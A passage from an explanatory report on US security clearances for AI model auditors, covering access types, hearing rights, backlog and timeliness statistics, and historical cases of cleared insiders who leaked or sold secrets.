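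If Grace moves to another cleared company that needs her for classified work, she shouldn't have to repeat the clearance process. Under *reciprocity*, the responsible agency must accept the earlier decision if the investigation behind it was thorough enough, unless the agency learns of serious adverse information that nobody has yet considered. Moving to an uncleared AI developer would end her access, and after a long enough break she would need a new decision before returning to classified work.

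She can also stay at the evaluator between the end of the CAISI contract and the start of another. Her access stops in between, but the evaluator can restore it without a new investigation as long as she remains eligible. This suits a small organisation that does classified work only occasionally, though it must keep reporting adverse information about her during the gap.

### Access that a clearance does not include

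A *collateral* clearance is an ordinary Confidential, Secret or Top Secret clearance. Some information needs separate permission from the authority responsible for it.

| Kind of access | What it protects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) | Intelligence sources, methods and analysis | A Tier 5 investigation, a nomination, approval from the granting authority, and a briefing known as indoctrination |
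| Special access program (SAP) | Unusually sensitive programs, such as some weapons projects | Approval for the particular program |
| L clearance | Less sensitive nuclear information, and other information up to Secret | A Tier 3 investigation and a decision by the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Q clearance | The most sensitive nuclear information, and other information up to Top Secret | A Tier 5 investigation and a decision by one of the same two agencies |

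The Bond Amendment sets further bars for access to SCI, special access programs and *Restricted Data*, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. It disqualifies people who have served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and people whom a court or agency has found mentally incompetent. Agencies can waive these bars in deserving cases, but not the ban on current drug users.

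The Energy Department decides its Q and L cases under a separate procedure in title 10 of the eCFR. It uses the same thirteen guidelines, according to its rule on GovInfo, but runs its own hearings. The department's *Summary of Decisions* (2026) reports that on 13 February 2026 a department judge ruled against a person whose case involved drugs and personal conduct.

The access an AI evaluator needs could depend on the test. Grace's Secret clearance might be enough for a test of a model's hacking skills. A test of whether the model could help someone design a nuclear weapon might require people with Q clearances to judge the answers. If the test questions drew on intercepted communications, the team would need SCI access, and cleared companies already complain that the military departments are slow to process their nominations for it.

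### What a non-citizen can get

The evaluator's eight foreign engineers can't get a personnel clearance at any level. The regulation requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that might require classified information. The only exception is the limited access authorization, which is for people with unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no available citizen has. The authorization doesn't cover Top Secret or intelligence information, nuclear secrets, information about secure communications, or anything another government has supplied. It covers NATO information only if the person comes from a NATO country, has a NATO certificate from that country's government, and is working on a NATO contract. Non-citizens can't get temporary eligibility, so they can't start work while officials consider the request.

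Under the rule for non-citizens, a Canadian who invented the testing method might qualify for one Secret project, but an audit firm couldn't staff a team this way. That matters in a field that recruits worldwide. The rule also treats permanent residents as non-citizens, even after twenty years in the United States.

### The right to a hearing

If the adjudicator instead decides against Grace, she has unusually strong protections because she works for a contractor. These protections come from a legal case about another engineer.

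William Greene was the general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations, and he lost his job. Much of the evidence came from people he could not question and whose names he never learned. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Defense Department to withdraw his clearance without letting him confront and cross-examine the witnesses. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution forbade the procedure.

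President Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865. It gives a contractor's employees a written statement of the reasons, a chance to reply, a hearing where a lawyer may represent them, and the right to cross-examine witnesses against them. The order makes exceptions for confidential informants and classified evidence. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out the procedure for applying these rights.

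DCSA would send Grace a *statement of reasons* listing each concern, such as her parents in Chengdu and the gummies. She would answer each point and could ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at DOHA. DOHA is part of the Defense Department but reports to its General Counsel, not to the people who investigated her. The government has to support any facts she disputes with "substantial evidence". This is a low standard, and Jones's *DOHA Hearings* quotes a DOHA decision that describes it as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". Grace then has to persuade the judge to clear her despite those facts. Either side can take the judge's decision to an appeal board.

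In one case, DCSA sent a statement of reasons to a software engineer at a defence contractor on 9 May 2025. She answered it, asked for a hearing and testified by video. The judge ruled against her on 30 January 2026, 266 days after the statement. For 43 of those days, a government shutdown kept all DOHA judges off work. A small evaluator might well have replaced her on the project by then.

Contractors' employees have had these hearings for 65 years, and the Defense Department is still trying to extend the same protections to its own civilians and soldiers. DCSA had been holding its own hearings, but in June 2026 the department's General Counsel ordered it to stop. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) reports that decisions based on those hearings are void and that DOHA must review the cases. According to the law firm JAG Defense, the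 reasoning is that an organisation that helped build the file can't also decide the appeal.

The hearing is available only when the government denies or revokes a clearance. Grace can't use it to challenge an evaluator that no longer needs her, or a refusal by CAISI to show her a particular document. Directive 4 also creates no right to judicial review, so she can't simply ask a court to weigh the guidelines again.

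### What a 98 percent approval rate shows

DOHA's director, Perry Russell-Hunter, told the March 2026 meeting that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to ISOO. Older figures also suggest that denials are rare. In fiscal year 2021 DCSA decided 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances, about 0.2 percent, according to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a post on a job board for cleared workers. According to the post, this percentage should not be treated as a denial rate, because it mixes different kinds of cases.

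The 98 percent approval rate has the same problem. It includes people who had been cleared before, so the rate for first-time applicants may be lower. The 98 percent also leaves out everyone who never applied. A regular cannabis user who doesn't want to stop has little reason to apply, and an employer choosing six people from 31 can avoid those whose cases look difficult. A strict system could therefore approve nearly everyone who completes the process.

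The 98 percent pass rate may not hold for AI researchers, who as a group probably have more close relatives abroad than defence workers do. On the other hand, well-paid engineers may have fewer financial problems, which were cited in 378 of the 486 contractor denials in 2017, according to the same post.

Russell-Hunter also said that DOHA had reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons over the past year and rejected 90, about 9 percent, as factually or legally inaccurate. This is good evidence that the review catches mistakes before an employee has to answer them, but 9 percent is also a fairly high error rate for documents that can end someone's career. The rejections didn't necessarily lead to approved clearances, because a flawed statement can still concern a real problem that DCSA could set out correctly. The figures also don't include how many of the other 934 people lost their cases.

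The rejection rate for first-time applicants would be more useful than any of these numbers. A participant at the meeting asked whether DCSA would start reporting applicant rejection rates, and ISOO's minutes, dated 16 June 2026, list the question as still unanswered.

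## How long clearances take, and what the backlog figures measure

For April to June 2026, official figures put a Top Secret case at either 60 days or 243 days. The first figure covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest cases. The second covers the whole process for contractors' staff, which is what matters to an applicant like Grace. Four terms help to keep such figures apart:

- The *inventory* is the number of investigations that are open on a given day, including those that arrived the day before.
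- The *backlog* is the part of the inventory that would not be there if the government met its own time targets. Officials and journalists often use the word for the whole inventory.
- *Investigation time* is the number of days investigators take to gather and report the facts.
- *End-to-end time* runs from the start of the application to the adjudication, so it also includes the paperwork at the beginning and the decision at the end.

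If cases arrive at a steady rate, the inventory equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one takes. The Performance Accountability Council leads vetting reform across the government. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March counted 142,000 initial high-risk investigations and 399,000 initial moderate-risk ones over the previous year, or about 390 and 1,090 a day. The high-risk group includes Top Secret cases and the moderate-risk group includes Secret cases, along with some government jobs that need no clearance. The goals are 45 days for high-risk cases and 15 days for moderate-risk ones, so an agency that met them with this caseload would have about 34,000 cases open at any time. DCSA had 100,696 at the end of March 2026, so roughly two-thirds of its inventory was above that level and counts as backlog in the strict sense.

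This estimate is rough because the inventory may include other types of case. It also depends on the government's goals, and the stricter goals it later set more than doubled the backlog on this definition. Under the older goals of 80 and 40 days, about 75,000 open cases would have been normal and the backlog would have been about 26,000.

### The inventory since 2018

The inventory peaked at about 725,000 cases in April 2018. The government had dropped its largest investigations contractor in 2014 and lost much of its capacity to investigate. The inventory fell over the next few years because the government added investigators and replaced many reinvestigations with automated checks, but it was rising again by 2024.

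The usual figure for the September 2024 backlog is about 290,000 cases, while the council's chart shows 259,000 for the quarter that ended that month. The two figures are probably compatible, because the council's inventory series has counted only initial investigations since 2022. Other types of case make up about 10 percent of the total, and adding them back gives about 288,000.

The inventory then fell to 98,000 in January 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council credits reforms at DCSA for the faster investigations. By the April to June quarter the inventory was back above 152,000, because the armed forces and other agencies sent in more requests and continuous vetting produced more alerts that needed an investigator. Some of the requests were for seasonal hiring, and some came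 from agencies upgrading the sensitivity of existing jobs. Follow-up cases from the alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter.

The follow-up cases account for about a third of the increase, and they are likely to keep coming. Czyz told Congress that continuous vetting alerts had grown from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025 (April to June 2025). People who already hold clearances now compete with new applicants for investigators' time.

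The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) charts a smaller inventory, 121,000, for the same quarter as the 152,000 figure. Leaving out the 27,000 follow-up cases would explain most of the difference, but the council does not say whether the chart includes them.

### From 60 days to 243

The table starts with the lowest figure for April to June 2026 and changes one thing at a time. The first three rows come from the council's two documents and cover the whole government. The last three use DCSA's averages for contractors' staff, as ClearanceJobs reported them.

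| What the figure counts | Top Secret or high risk (days) | Secret or moderate risk (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90 percent, supplemental figure | 60 | 40 |
| Investigation only, fastest 90 percent, main report | 67 | 49 |
| Investigation only, all cases | 82 | 57 |
| Investigation only, all cases, contractors' staff | 97 | 59 |
| With initiation (20 and 21 days) | 117 | 80 |
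| With adjudication (126 and 117 days) | 243 | 197 |

The council gives both 60 and 67 days for what looks like the same measure. The 60-day figure probably describes the end of the quarter, and the 67-day figure the whole quarter. The council did something similar in the previous quarter, when it announced that high-risk investigations were down to 57 days "by the end of the quarter" and later gave the quarter's average as 90.

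The next increase, from 67 days to 82, comes from averaging all high-risk investigations instead of only the fastest 90 percent. Congress set the "fastest 90 percent" standard in 2004, and the council began to replace it with an average of all cases in the April to June report. The two figures imply that the slowest tenth of high-risk investigations took about 217 days each. The same calculation gives about 129 days for the slowest tenth of moderate-risk investigations. An applicant with parents in Chengdu and recent cannabis use has a good chance of being in the slowest tenth.

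Initiation and adjudication together account for 146 of the 183 days between the lowest figure and the highest, so most of the gap is not due to averages. Adjudication, the longest stage, accounts for 126 days by itself. The 60-day figure covers only the investigation, so it understates how long a clearance takes.

DCSA has changed how it counts waits, so the 243 days don't show that they have grown. Before the change, the wait for Top Secret was shortening slightly. Contractors' staff waited an average of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in October to December 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). On the same measure, Top Secret had taken 239 days a year earlier, according to DCSA's slides in the ISOO minutes.

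Contractors' staff wait longer than government employees and soldiers. *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a recruitment blog, gives government-wide averages for October to December 2025 of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret. Like the contractor figures of 227 and 156 days, these cover the fastest 90 percent, so the two sets are comparable. Contractors' staff waited 22 days longer than the government-wide average for Top Secret and 64 days longer for Secret, the level that Grace needs. The official numbers are not very stable, since the council's previous report gave the 92-day figure as 104.

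### How the queue moved to the adjudicators

DCSA's slides for the March 2026 meeting show how many contractors' cases were waiting at each stage. At the end of fiscal 2025, about 23,800 were with investigators and 5,800 were with adjudicators. By 21 February 2026, the investigators' caseload had fallen to 13,500, but the adjudicators' had risen to about 12,100, so the total was only about 4,000 lower.

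According to ISOO, Donna McLeod, a DCSA adviser on personnel security, told the meeting that working through the investigations had sent a very large number of cases to adjudicators. She said they now had an active backlog of 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases. DCSA was trying to close new cases quickly if they raised no problems, and she expected adjudication times to improve noticeably by the next quarter.

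The later averages of 126 and 117 days don't look like much of an improvement, although DCSA had changed its method by then. They might also overstate how long a new applicant will wait. A case enters the average only when it is finished, so closing a 300-day-old case raises that quarter's average even though it shortens the queue. Conversely, an agency that closes its easy cases first can report short times while the hard ones wait.

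Automation could help with the easy cases. A shared service called eVetting uses fixed rules to decide cases with few or no problems, and it already has rules for Secret cases. The council wants 68 agencies to use it, and 39 had adopted it by June 2026. It would do little for Grace, because a person needs to evaluate her file.

### Errors in the official statistics

Comparisons between current waits and those of a few years ago must also allow for errors in the data. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) used individual case records to recalculate 305 statistics based on seven agencies' data for April to June 2024, and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 timeliness figures, which ODNI officials watch most closely, 36 were wrong, by between 1 and 63 percent.

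Thirty of those 36 errors came from one mistake at DCSA. To report on the fastest 90 percent of cases, an agency should drop the 10 percent with the longest end-to-end times and calculate every average from the rest. DCSA dropped those cases from the end-to-end average, but separately dropped the slowest 10 percent in each phase from that phase's average.

Suppose there are ten applicants. One waits 300 days for investigators and 20 for an adjudicator. Another waits 60 days for investigators and 400 for an adjudicator. The other eight each wait 80 days for investigators and 50 for an adjudicator. The correct method drops the second applicant, who has the longest total, and gives an average investigation time of 104 days. DCSA's method instead dropped the slowest investigation, the first applicant's 300 days, and would have given an average of 78 days.

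DCSA used this method for five years, from fiscal 2020 until it corrected the error at the start of fiscal 2025, and Congress and the public received the resulting figures. GAO found that the error affected the timeliness figures for 95 percent of clearances across the government and always made the process look faster. For example, the General Services Administration's average for initiation appeared as 28 days instead of 36. The error also led ODNI to record wrongly that the Defense Department had met a goal for contractors' staff.

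Averaging all cases removes this error because it includes the slowest tenth. But ODNI also started counting only when the applicant submitted the form, so its figures left out the 3 to 10 days people typically spend filling it in, and another 2 to 5 days if they have to correct it. ODNI told GAO that it would start counting this time in fiscal 2026. At the March 2026 meeting, however, officials confirmed to a participant that "initiate" still meant the period after the applicant had submitted the form. If the 20 and 21 days in DCSA's latest averages use the same definition, they leave out up to 15 days of Grace's wait.

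GAO chose its seven agencies deliberately, so its error rates don't apply to every agency. It also had to assume that the case records were right. Still, DCSA's mistake clearly made clearances look faster than they were, so some of the apparent slowdown since the early 2020s may come from more accurate calculations.

### The computer system that was due in 2019

The government has been counting on a new computer system, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), to speed up the work. It began building NBIS in 2016, a year after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The Defense Department planned to finish in 2019. It missed that date and several later ones, and in early 2024 DCSA paused the project to rethink it.

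DCSA has since given up on building everything from scratch. It is moving the records to the cloud and rewriting the old systems' code, and aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027. The department spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems up to fiscal 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

Czyz told Congress in February 2026 that GAO now considers the cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule. DCSA has not worked out the project's *critical path*, the chain of tasks in which any delay would push back the finish, and it has not analysed the risks to the schedule as a whole. Project officials said that a critical path would misrepresent and constrain the flexible way they develop software. GAO was not persuaded, and the project's delays support GAO's position. The government pushed back at least 46 percent of the NBIS milestones between April 2025 and January 2026.

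The delay matters to applicants because the government was relying on NBIS to automate decisions in low-risk cases, freeing adjudicators for the others. The government has also postponed the end of its wider vetting reform from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2028. An AI evaluator that applies in 2027 can expect something close to the current process, with the current queues.

### The company's wait

The evaluator's own wait for a facility clearance is harder to estimate. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* quotes DCSA as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline". According to her post, DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year and was returning 67 percent of them as incomplete in December 2025. By comparison, agencies and contractors have to fix and resubmit 2.9 percent of individual applications, which takes an average of 12.5 days each time.

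*The Facility Clearance Bottleneck*, by the compliance firm ISI, puts the average at "120–180+ days" and says a returned package adds weeks or months. ISI is developing software to catch the errors that cause these returns, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. Even so, its range might be too low for a company starting from nothing. The evaluator's chief executive and operations manager both need Secret clearances before DCSA can issue the final facility clearance, and Secret clearances take 197 days on average. The range is more plausible for companies whose managers are already cleared.

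A secure room could take longer than either clearance. In March 2026, industry representatives complained of waits of 12 to 18 months, though these may not apply to every company. In their slides in the ISOO minutes, they blamed "a significant backlog at a single accrediting organization", which they didn't name, and connected the complaint to rules against electronic eavesdropping. An evaluator that needs a specially protected room for intelligence material could face this delay, but one that sends six people to a government building avoids it.

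### Five hundred auditors and a 30-day review

Clearing 500 AI auditors at Top Secret would add about 0.35 percent to the 142,000 high-risk investigations that DCSA handles in a year. At that rate, DCSA gets through 500 cases in less than a day and a half, so other applicants would hardly notice. If the auditors needed only Secret clearances, they would add about 0.13 percent to the moderate-risk cases.

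Each auditor would have to go through the clearance queue. Suppose Grace submits her form on 4 January 2027 and her case takes exactly the average time for a contractor's Secret clearance. Her investigation would begin on 25 January and end on 25 March, and she would get a decision on 20 July. A colleague who applied for Top Secret on the same day would wait until 4 September.

Suppose a developer submits a new model on 4 January for the 30-day pre-release review that follows from Executive Order 14409. The review ends on 3 February, nine days after investigators received Grace's file. By the time she can open a Secret document, six such reviews could have been completed one after another. Leading developers release new models every few months, so the model she applied to test may already have a successor.

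Faster processing won't close this gap by itself. The government's eventual end-to-end targets are 75 days for high-risk cases and 40 for moderate-risk ones. Even if it met both, an auditor who applied on the day a review began would still be waiting when the review ended. Because there are so few auditors, the government could process them first without delaying other applicants much, but investigators and adjudicators would still need time to do the work.

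Interim access is quicker. The closest published measure is the *preliminary determination*, an early decision that lets someone start work while the full investigation continues. From April to June 2026, these decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk cases and 11 for moderate-risk ones. An auditor cleared on that schedule would have 6 or 19 days left of a 30-day review. But these figures are weak evidence of how long interim access takes. The Performance Accountability Council says that agencies measure the time inconsistently and that only about half of them responded in the previous quarter. Permission to start work also doesn't necessarily include permission to read secrets, since a new employee can begin with unclassified duties. Grace probably won't get interim access anyway.

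Hiring someone who already has a clearance is the fastest option. The Defense Department takes about two days on average to accept a person it has already vetted at the same or a higher level, so an auditor hired this way could take part in almost the whole review. That average applies only within the department. In January 2024 GAO reported that ODNI had no reliable data on how far agencies accept one another's clearances.

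An unresolved alert can also hold up a transfer. According to Jamison, LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor MANTECH said in September 2026 that open continuous vetting alerts had delayed employees moving to new positions or programs. Contractors have no official estimate of how long DCSA takes to settle an alert. Homeland Security's slides for the March meeting show averages ranging from about 15 to 71 days across its own offices and agencies. An auditor who has been cleared for years could therefore miss a review because of an open alert.

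If outside auditors are to see classified material during a 30-day review, most of them will need clearances before the model arrives. The rules forbid the evaluator to build up a reserve of cleared employees, so it can't clear staff before it has work for them. CAISI could solve this with a standing contract for repeated tests, which would give the six auditors a continuing need for access, so they would wait for clearances only once. If one of them resigned, however, an uncleared replacement would wait an average of 197 days for the same clearance, and the team would have to do several reviews with five people.

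## Leaks by cleared contractor staff

The months of waiting for a clearance are worthwhile only if vetting makes people less likely to give secrets away. Several cleared contractors have done so, and their cases differ in ways that matter for AI auditors:

- *Disclosure to the press* makes secrets public, often because the person objects to what the government is doing.
- *Espionage* passes them to a foreign government.
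- *Hoarding* means taking them home without passing them on.
- *Theft for sale* hands them to a buyer for money.

### Edward Snowden and the press

In June 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists documents he had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), where he worked as a contractor. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the number he removed at more than 1.5 million. Snowden and other critics reject the committee's conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). The committee did not interview him or his colleagues. Its account of his vetting is probably more reliable than its judgement of his character, because the vetting account draws on agency records.

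In 2005 a University of Maryland research centre sponsored Snowden for a Top Secret clearance to work at its reception desk. The only adverse information investigators found came from a woman who knew him and advised against giving him access. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph. He then worked for the CIA, where a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008.

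In March 2009 Snowden applied to an NSA contractor. The NSA checked the intelligence agencies' shared database on 31 March, found nothing adverse and approved him a week later. A flag, whose nature is redacted, was later added to his record, but the database did not alert the NSA. The House Intelligence Committee could not determine whether the NSA would have acted on the flag had it known. In September 2010 the CIA refused Snowden access to CIA information because of the flag.

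Edward Snowden's periodic reinvestigation ended in May 2011 and found no problems. A private firm, US Investigations Services (USIS), did the work, and government counterintelligence officials later judged it incomplete. The investigators had not tried to confirm his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there, and they found no character references besides his mother and girlfriend.

By 2012 Snowden was a systems administrator in Hawaii whose privileges gave him access to files well beyond his own work. He began mass downloads on 12 July, a few weeks after a manager reprimanded him over an email quarrel. A colleague noticed that he was storing far more data than most people and asked why, but his answer was consistent with his duties. Nobody stopped him before he flew to Hong Kong ten months later.

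### Benjamin Bishop and espionage

Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, was a cyber defence specialist working as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii. He held a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Bishop, then 59, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in June 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information about nuclear war plans, missile defence and early-warning radar.

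Herbig mentions no concern in the contractor's earlier vetting. No background check before June 2011, when the two met, could have found the affair. His duty to report foreign contacts should have revealed it, but that depended on his honesty, and he gave false details about her on the forms. The authorities arrested him in March 2013, about 21 months after the relationship's first meeting. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

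### Harold Martin's hoard

Harold Martin took secrets home for nearly 20 years. At least seven private companies employed him between 1993 and 2016 and assigned him to various government agencies, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Every assignment required a clearance, and at times he held one as high as Bishop's. The department does not describe what his background investigations found, but he kept his access.

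Physical security did not stop him either. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) cites a news story about the case in which a former employee said, "Disneyland has more physical security checks than we had."

Agents raided his home in August 2016. He had come under suspicion as the source for the Shadow Brokers, a group that had posted leaked information about NSA hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* (2019). Officials never found proof that he had shared anything, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019), and the German broadcaster DW reported that the judge saw no evidence that he had intended to share it. Hoarding classified material still does damage, because the government often has to treat it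 as compromised and may have to change or abandon the programs it describes.

### Peter Williams and theft for sale

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence company L3Harris that makes *exploits*, tools for breaking into computers and phones through software flaws. He stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Williams admitted that the thefts cost the company $35 million.

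The Justice Department's account does not cover how Peter Williams was vetted or how investigators caught him. Australia had presumably vetted him, because he had earlier worked for its signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Insurance Journal (2025) cites a Justice Department statement that his employer was a cleared contractor, but as a foreign citizen he could not have held an ordinary US clearance.

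Williams is the closest parallel to an AI auditor. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, so they did not need to show that anything was classified. The secrets belonged to a company, and a foreign buyer would pay well for them. The broker already had all eight components when a judge sentenced Williams in February 2026.

### Government employees do it too

Government personnel have done much the same. Chelsea Manning, a soldier, gave a large collection of secrets to the public. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba, spied for that country for 17 years. Cuban intelligence had trained her before she rose to that post, and her vetting did not detect that she was already a spy.

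Nghia Pho worked directly for the NSA and, like Martin, took home large amounts of highly classified material. He received 66 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*. Jack Teixeira, who posted secrets in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, was a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard.

Contractors don't stand out in the statistics on espionage. Herbig's study from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences from 1947 to 2015, and it counts leaks to the press as a type of espionage. Contractors made up 12 percent of those who began before 1980, 11 percent of those who began in the 1980s, and 21 percent of those who began from 1990 on. Herbig thinks the rise probably reflects the government hiring more contractors after the 11 September 2001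 attacks.

Contractors are now roughly a quarter of everyone with a clearance, which is the fair baseline for these shares. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 20 had jobs unrelated to their espionage and two had unknown jobs. Contractors were 14 of the other 45, or 31 percent. Jaros and colleagues, also at PERSEREC, studied people who stole Defense Department material and found 12 contractors, 18 federal employees and 44 members of the armed forces, which makes contractors 16 percent of the three groups. There is no good evidence that contractors are more likely to leak than government staff, because one figure is above a quarter, the other is below it, and both are based on few cases.

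### The USIS case

Contracting did matter in a scandal over background checks. USIS, the firm that reinvestigated Snowden, began as a federal office that the government privatised in 1996. By 2014 it was doing more background investigations than any other federal contractor. Under its contract, USIS had to review the quality of each case before sending it to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most vetting. OPM paid 90 percent of the price when a case arrived and the rest when it closed, so USIS earned more by sending cases faster.

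Blake Percival, a USIS manager, alleged in a whistleblower lawsuit that the firm was "dumping" cases, or submitting them as finished without reviewing them or, in some cases, investigating them at all. He said USIS fired him in June 2011 because he refused to take part. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit and alleged that USIS dumped at least 665,000 investigations between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40 percent of its total, according to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014).

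In 2011, OPM noticed that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports in one week, an average of 3,278 each. Over a 40-hour week, that is more than one report a minute per person. USIS blamed a gap in OPM's systems.

USIS's vetting looked very successful if judged only by its speed. In October 2008 the company reported that it had cut the number of cases that were 180 days old from 21,000 to 50 in a single quarter.

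USIS and its parent company, which had filed for bankruptcy, settled the allegations by giving up claims to payments worth at least $30 million. The Justice Department noted that there had been no determination of liability. The lawsuit was separate from the firm's review of Snowden, according to Reuters reporter Raymond.

USIS had also investigated Aaron Alexis, a subcontractor's employee with a Secret clearance who killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. Neither his case nor Snowden's proves that dumping let a dangerous person through, because an investigation can miss warning signs even if someone reviews the report properly. But a quality review is meant to catch gaps like the failure to contact Snowden's CIA supervisors.

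### How often cleared people leak

Herbig's 209 cases work out at about three a year, but nobody knows the true rate. The cases include some people who were never convicted, such as defectors, but only if the case became public. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that the government has not made public or uncovered.

Many of the 209 were also outside the clearance system. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 37 had a clearance at the time, 29 did not, and the status of one is unknown. Vetting could not have screened out the 29, although some people without clearances worked with a cleared accomplice.

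The 37 cleared offenders give a rough minimum rate. They began offending over a span of 26 years, or about 1.4 a year. If roughly 3.8 million people held clearances throughout, as now, that is about 0.4 known offenders per million people per year, or 11 per million over a 30-year career. The real rate must be higher, since some spies operate for years before they are caught. Of the 79 offenders whose activities Jaros and colleagues could date, 11 had carried on for more than ten years.

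Jaros and colleagues studied 83 people arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Only nine appear to have sought or kept a job in order to steal. The researchers found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74, and they conclude that the overwhelming majority turned malicious after they were hired. An investigator can't discover an intention that someone forms later, and the researchers call background investigations "just the start" of a security program.

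The researchers also compared the offenders' conduct before arrest with the 13 adjudicative guidelines. Foreign influence came up in 64 of the 83 cases, financial problems in 21 and drugs in 12. Taken at face value, these counts make Grace's weekly calls to Chengdu look more worrying than her use of cannabis gummies.

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. The study has no comparison group of cleared people who kept their secrets, so it can't show whether foreign ties were more common among offenders than among their colleagues. Vetting may also have kept out many people with debts or drug problems. These problems would then be rare among cleared offenders even if they do make people more likely to leak.

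### Twenty thousand flags for fifty leakers

Something this rare is hard to find, even with an accurate test. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for clearances and 100 of them will leak. That is about nine times the minimum rate above, so it allows for many undetected cases. Suppose also that screening catches half of the future leakers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. Both accuracy figures are invented because the real ones are unknown.

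| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future leakers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| Total | 20,048 | 979,952 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 400 flagged people is a future leaker. If the government refused clearance to everyone flagged, it would turn away nearly 20,000 harmless people to stop 50 leakers, and the other 50 leakers would still get in. The rate of leakers among those with access would fall by about half, from one in 10,000 to one in 19,600.

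Catching more leakers barely improves the odds that a flagged person is a leaker. If the screening caught all 100, about one flagged person in 200 would be a leaker. Reducing false alarms would help more, but for even half of the flags to be correct, the screening could wrongly flag no more than one harmless person in 20,000.

The government could instead check the flagged people a second time. Suppose the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would leave about 425 people under suspicion, of whom 25 are leakers. One leaker in 17 suspects is far better than one in 400, but the two checks together would now miss 75 of the 100 leakers.

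For 500 AI auditors at the same rates, the expected number of future leakers is 0.05, so there is about a 95 percent chance that the group contains none. The screening would still wrongly flag about ten people.

### What vetting does besides prediction

The arithmetic assumes a fixed number of 100 future leakers, but vetting may deter some of them from applying. A person who hopes to sell secrets might avoid a job that involves fingerprints, interviews and questions about foreign bank accounts. This could be why only nine of the 83 offenders in the PERSEREC study took or kept a job in order to steal. Alternatively, such people may be rare or good at avoiding arrest. A study of people who were caught can't distinguish between these explanations, so the size of the deterrent effect is unknown.

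Vetting also removes people who are plainly unsuitable. An adjudicator can refuse a current drug user or someone who lied on the form without predicting whether they would leak. Some of the 19,998 "false alarms" would therefore be people the government had good reason to turn away. About 98 percent of real cases end favourably, and the rest are not necessarily mistakes.

Clearance also helps prosecutors, because a cleared employee who has signed a nondisclosure agreement can hardly claim not to have known the rules. Martin had received years of training in how to handle classified information, and he admitted that he knew he had no authority to keep it at home. This advantage is smaller for commercial secrets, since Williams's conviction shows that prosecutors can win under trade-secret law without relying on classification.

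Warnings also become more useful once someone has a record at work. The CIA had employed Snowden for more than two years when the flag went into his record, and the flag later kept him out of the agency's systems. The NSA missed it because of a database fault, which the government has since fixed. Continuous vetting can add to that record, but colleagues often see things that no database contains. In 32 of the 83 PERSEREC cases, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. In 21 cases the offender had talked about the thefts to someone other than an accomplice or handler.

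These benefits justify some vetting of people who will handle dangerous secrets, but a clearance is not proof that its holder won't leak.

### One auditor with several companies' secrets

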